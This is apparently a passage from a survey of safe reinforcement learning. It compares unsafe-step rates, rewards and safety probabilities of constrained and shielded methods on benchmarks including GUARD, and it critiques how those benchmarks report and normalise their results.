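Zhang and colleagues compared five methods that do not need a model of the system. They built all of them on TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and trained each five times per task. Every unsafe step had a cost of 1 and every other step a cost of 0. The table shows the percentage of unsafe steps on five of the six tasks, first for the final policy and then for the whole of training:

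| Method | Speed limit | Pole balancing | Path following | Pushing | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 95.3 / 62.6 | 12.9 / 20.0 | 48.4 / 42.2 | 12.6 / 12.4 | 3.8 / 6.2 |
| SafeLayer | 12.7 / 8.0 | 7.0 / 18.3 | 18.8 / 39.4 | 6.3 / 12.9 | 2.6 / 4.0 |
| Recovery RL | 15.1 / 8.3 | 0.10 / 16.6 | 6.2 / 25.1 | 0.66 / 6.2 | 2.8 / 5.4 |
| Lagrangian, one multiplier | 27.2 / 8.0 | 0.03 / 9.1 | 5.8 / 12.2 | 6.3 / 10.4 | 1.9 / 2.3 |
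| FAC, a multiplier per state | 1.1 / 1.9 | 0.02 / 2.1 | 6.3 / 11.9 | 3.5 / 4.3 | 0.66 / 1.3 |
| USL | 0.63 / 0.63 | 0.00 / 1.8 | 0.17 / 5.4 | 0.17 / 1.6 | 0.85 / 1.3 |

USL, which Zhang and colleagues designed themselves, did best on four of these tasks and close to best on driving. It is still not state-wise safe, since a rate of 0.63% means about six unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode.

Some of the published figures need checking. On path following, the paper's separate test of USL's two parts gives 24.2% for the unconstrained policy and 0.09% for USL, about half the rates above. On the pushing task, SafeLayer and the single multiplier have identical final rates and margins of error, which may be a copying mistake.

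USL's effect on reward depended on the task. On the speed-limit task, where running faster brings more reward, USL received 30% less than the unconstrained policy, and on path following it received 3% less. On the pushing task, USL scored 0.96 and the unconstrained policy only 0.16, probably because the obstacle stood on the direct route to the target and collisions made the task harder to finish.

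SafeLayer had no violations in Dalal and colleagues' experiments, so its results here are surprisingly poor. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in its linear model and to its looking only one step ahead. Their choice of cost probably also contributed. SafeLayer was designed for a signal that changes gradually as danger approaches, such as the distance to a wall, but their cost stays at 0 until a violation happens.

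They also tested whether methods for cumulative constraints could satisfy state-wise ones. On the pole-balancing task, Constrained Policy Optimization and two Lagrangian methods with a budget of zero failed to improve their policies and still incurred costs, while USL reached zero cost. The first three methods learn only from the current policy's data, whereas USL also reuses older data, so the kind of constraint may not fully explain the difference.

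### GUARD

A much larger benchmark, by Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, has 72 test setups that combine different robots, tasks and hazards. It compares an unconstrained algorithm with seven safe ones built on it, all with a cost target of zero. The safe methods fall into three groups:

- Lagrangian-type methods: a single multiplier, FAC, and IPO, which uses a penalty that grows steeply near the limit.
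- Constrained Policy Optimization and PCPO, a variant that projects each updated policy back towards the budget.
- Hierarchical methods: SafeLayer and USL.

The paper contradicts itself on which group is safest. Its overview says that the hierarchical methods reduce cost more than the others, but its analysis by group ranks the Lagrangian group first, the Constrained Policy Optimization group second and the hierarchical group last. That ranking averages the methods within each group across four setups, which use a simple robot and a four-legged one. Neither statement is a sound basis for choosing a class.

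Zhao and colleagues found no consistent trend across all groups as robots became more complex, but the results for individual robots are more useful. SafeLayer kept costs low on the drone and the three-joint arm but failed on the four-legged robot, where a linear model fits the cost badly. On the robot arms, the Lagrangian group had trouble earning reward, while the hierarchical group did well on both reward and safety.

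Some rankings also change between benchmarks. In GUARD, FAC earned reward more reliably than a single multiplier but had higher costs. In the table above, FAC's final policy was safer on four of the five tasks. The underlying learning algorithms differ, which may be enough to reverse the order.

A simpler explanation for USL's weak results in GUARD is that Zhao and colleagues may have left out the penalty that helps train its policy. They describe only how USL corrects actions. If they did leave out the penalty, their results apply to only part of the method. On the speed-limit task, USL was far less safe without it.

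GUARD also divides each method's cost by the unconstrained algorithm's cost, which can make a harder task look safer. Suppose the unconstrained cost rises from 5 to 10 when the hazards begin chasing the robot, and a safe method's cost rises from 2 to 3. The normalised cost falls from 0.4 to 0.3, although the robot is in danger more often. Zhao and colleagues conclude from such scores that most methods learned safer behaviour with moving hazards, but the scores alone do not establish this.

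### Guarantees against no guarantees

None of the methods in the last two benchmarks has a guarantee of state-wise safety, so those benchmarks cannot test whether a guarantee makes a difference. The 2026 experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* can. They compare its shield with two older shields, MPS and DMPS, and with two methods that limit expected cost. Each cell below gives the average reward at the end of training and, in brackets, the measured probability of safety:

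| Environment | New shield | DMPS | Constrained Policy Optimization | PPO with a multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart at a target speed | 30.7 (1.000) | 65.1 (1.000) | 152 (0.980) | 171 (0.811) |
| Car on a mountain | 91.3 (1.000) | 81.2 (1.000) | −30.4 (0.995) | 73.2 (0.884) |
| Second obstacle course | 22.9 (1.000) | 20.2 (1.000) | 15.3 (0.939) | 34.2 (0.000) |
| Road with a speed limit | 23.0 (1.000) | 22.8 (1.000) | 22.9 (0.974) | 22.9 (0.000) |

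All three shields had a measured safety of 1.000 in all ten environments. Constrained Policy Optimization achieved this in two, and PPO with a multiplier in one.

In the road task, breaking the speed limit brought no extra reward. In the cart task, the new shield earned less than a fifth of PPO's reward. Constrained Policy Optimization earned about five times as much as the shield, with a measured safety of 0.98, equal to the bound the paper gives for its shield. A user who can accept 2% of runs being unsafe might prefer Constrained Policy Optimization, although its measured safety on this task doesn't guarantee the same safety on another.

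The paper acknowledges that the comparison is unfair in both directions. Its shield starts with a backup controller and a known safe region, which the two unshielded methods lack. MPS and DMPS need the exact equations, and the researchers ran them without disturbances or sensor noise.

In the driving experiments of Oh and colleagues, Constrained Policy Optimization had the most violations of the four methods on the goal task and the second most on the circle task, while the simulating filter had none. After the common budget of 100,000 steps on the goal task, its reward was much lower than the others', but it caught up when trained to convergence. Reward after a fixed budget therefore depends partly on how fast a method learns.

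### Whether the classes predict the results

In these experiments, the "Guarantee" column is the best predictor of violations. Methods with a guarantee had no violations once the guarantee's conditions held, while almost every method without a guarantee had some. This is partly a selection effect, because researchers test methods with guarantees on systems for which they can supply the required knowledge.

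Most of those systems are small. The pendulum has two state variables and the quadrotor six. The simulated hopping robot has eleven, but the shield never let the learner act. The car in Oh and colleagues' experiments is an exception, with more than 40 observed variables, but stopping was a safe fallback that the filter could check by simulation. The number of variables seems to limit these methods less than the need for someone to provide a safe fallback and check that it will work.

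The other columns predict much less. SafeLayer and USL are both hierarchical and use action optimisation, but are at opposite ends of Zhang and colleagues' results. The timing labels even predict the wrong order. The survey's table lists SafeLayer and Recovery RL as in-training and USL as asymptotic, yet USL had far fewer violations during training on all five tasks shown above.

Part of that reversal comes from the test design. Zhang and colleagues let SafeLayer and Recovery RL run without corrections for the first 20% of training, while their safety models learned. GUARD similarly uses the first third of training for its hierarchical methods. If an unprotected learner is unsafe on 12% of its steps, leaving it unprotected for a third of training makes 4% of all training steps unsafe, even if the layer works perfectly afterwards.

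### Other differences between the methods compared

Tuning can change how the methods rank. Zhang and colleagues found that Lagrangian methods, especially FAC, were very sensitive to how fast the multiplier changes, but they used one setting for all six tasks. A poor result for FAC may therefore reflect a poor setting. USL has an advantage here because its results hardly changed once its penalty was large enough.

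The constraints also differ between methods. Krasowski and colleagues require the system never to leave a safe set. GUARD sets a target of zero total cost. Zhang and colleagues limit the discounted future cost to 0.1, which with $\gamma = 0.99$ still allows a violation 100 steps ahead with a probability of up to 27%, since $0.1/0.99^{100} \approx 0.27$. A method can meet its own constraint and still score poorly when tests count unsafe steps.

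Prior knowledge is harder to equalise, but one way is to train every learning algorithm with and without the same shield. Comparing the two runs of one algorithm shows what the shield contributes, and comparing different algorithms under the same shield shows what the learning method contributes. Krasowski and colleagues' experiment has this design, but it does not include algorithms with their own constraint, such as Constrained Policy Optimization or SCPO. Adding them would show whether training a policy to respect the constraint reduces how often the shield intervenes.
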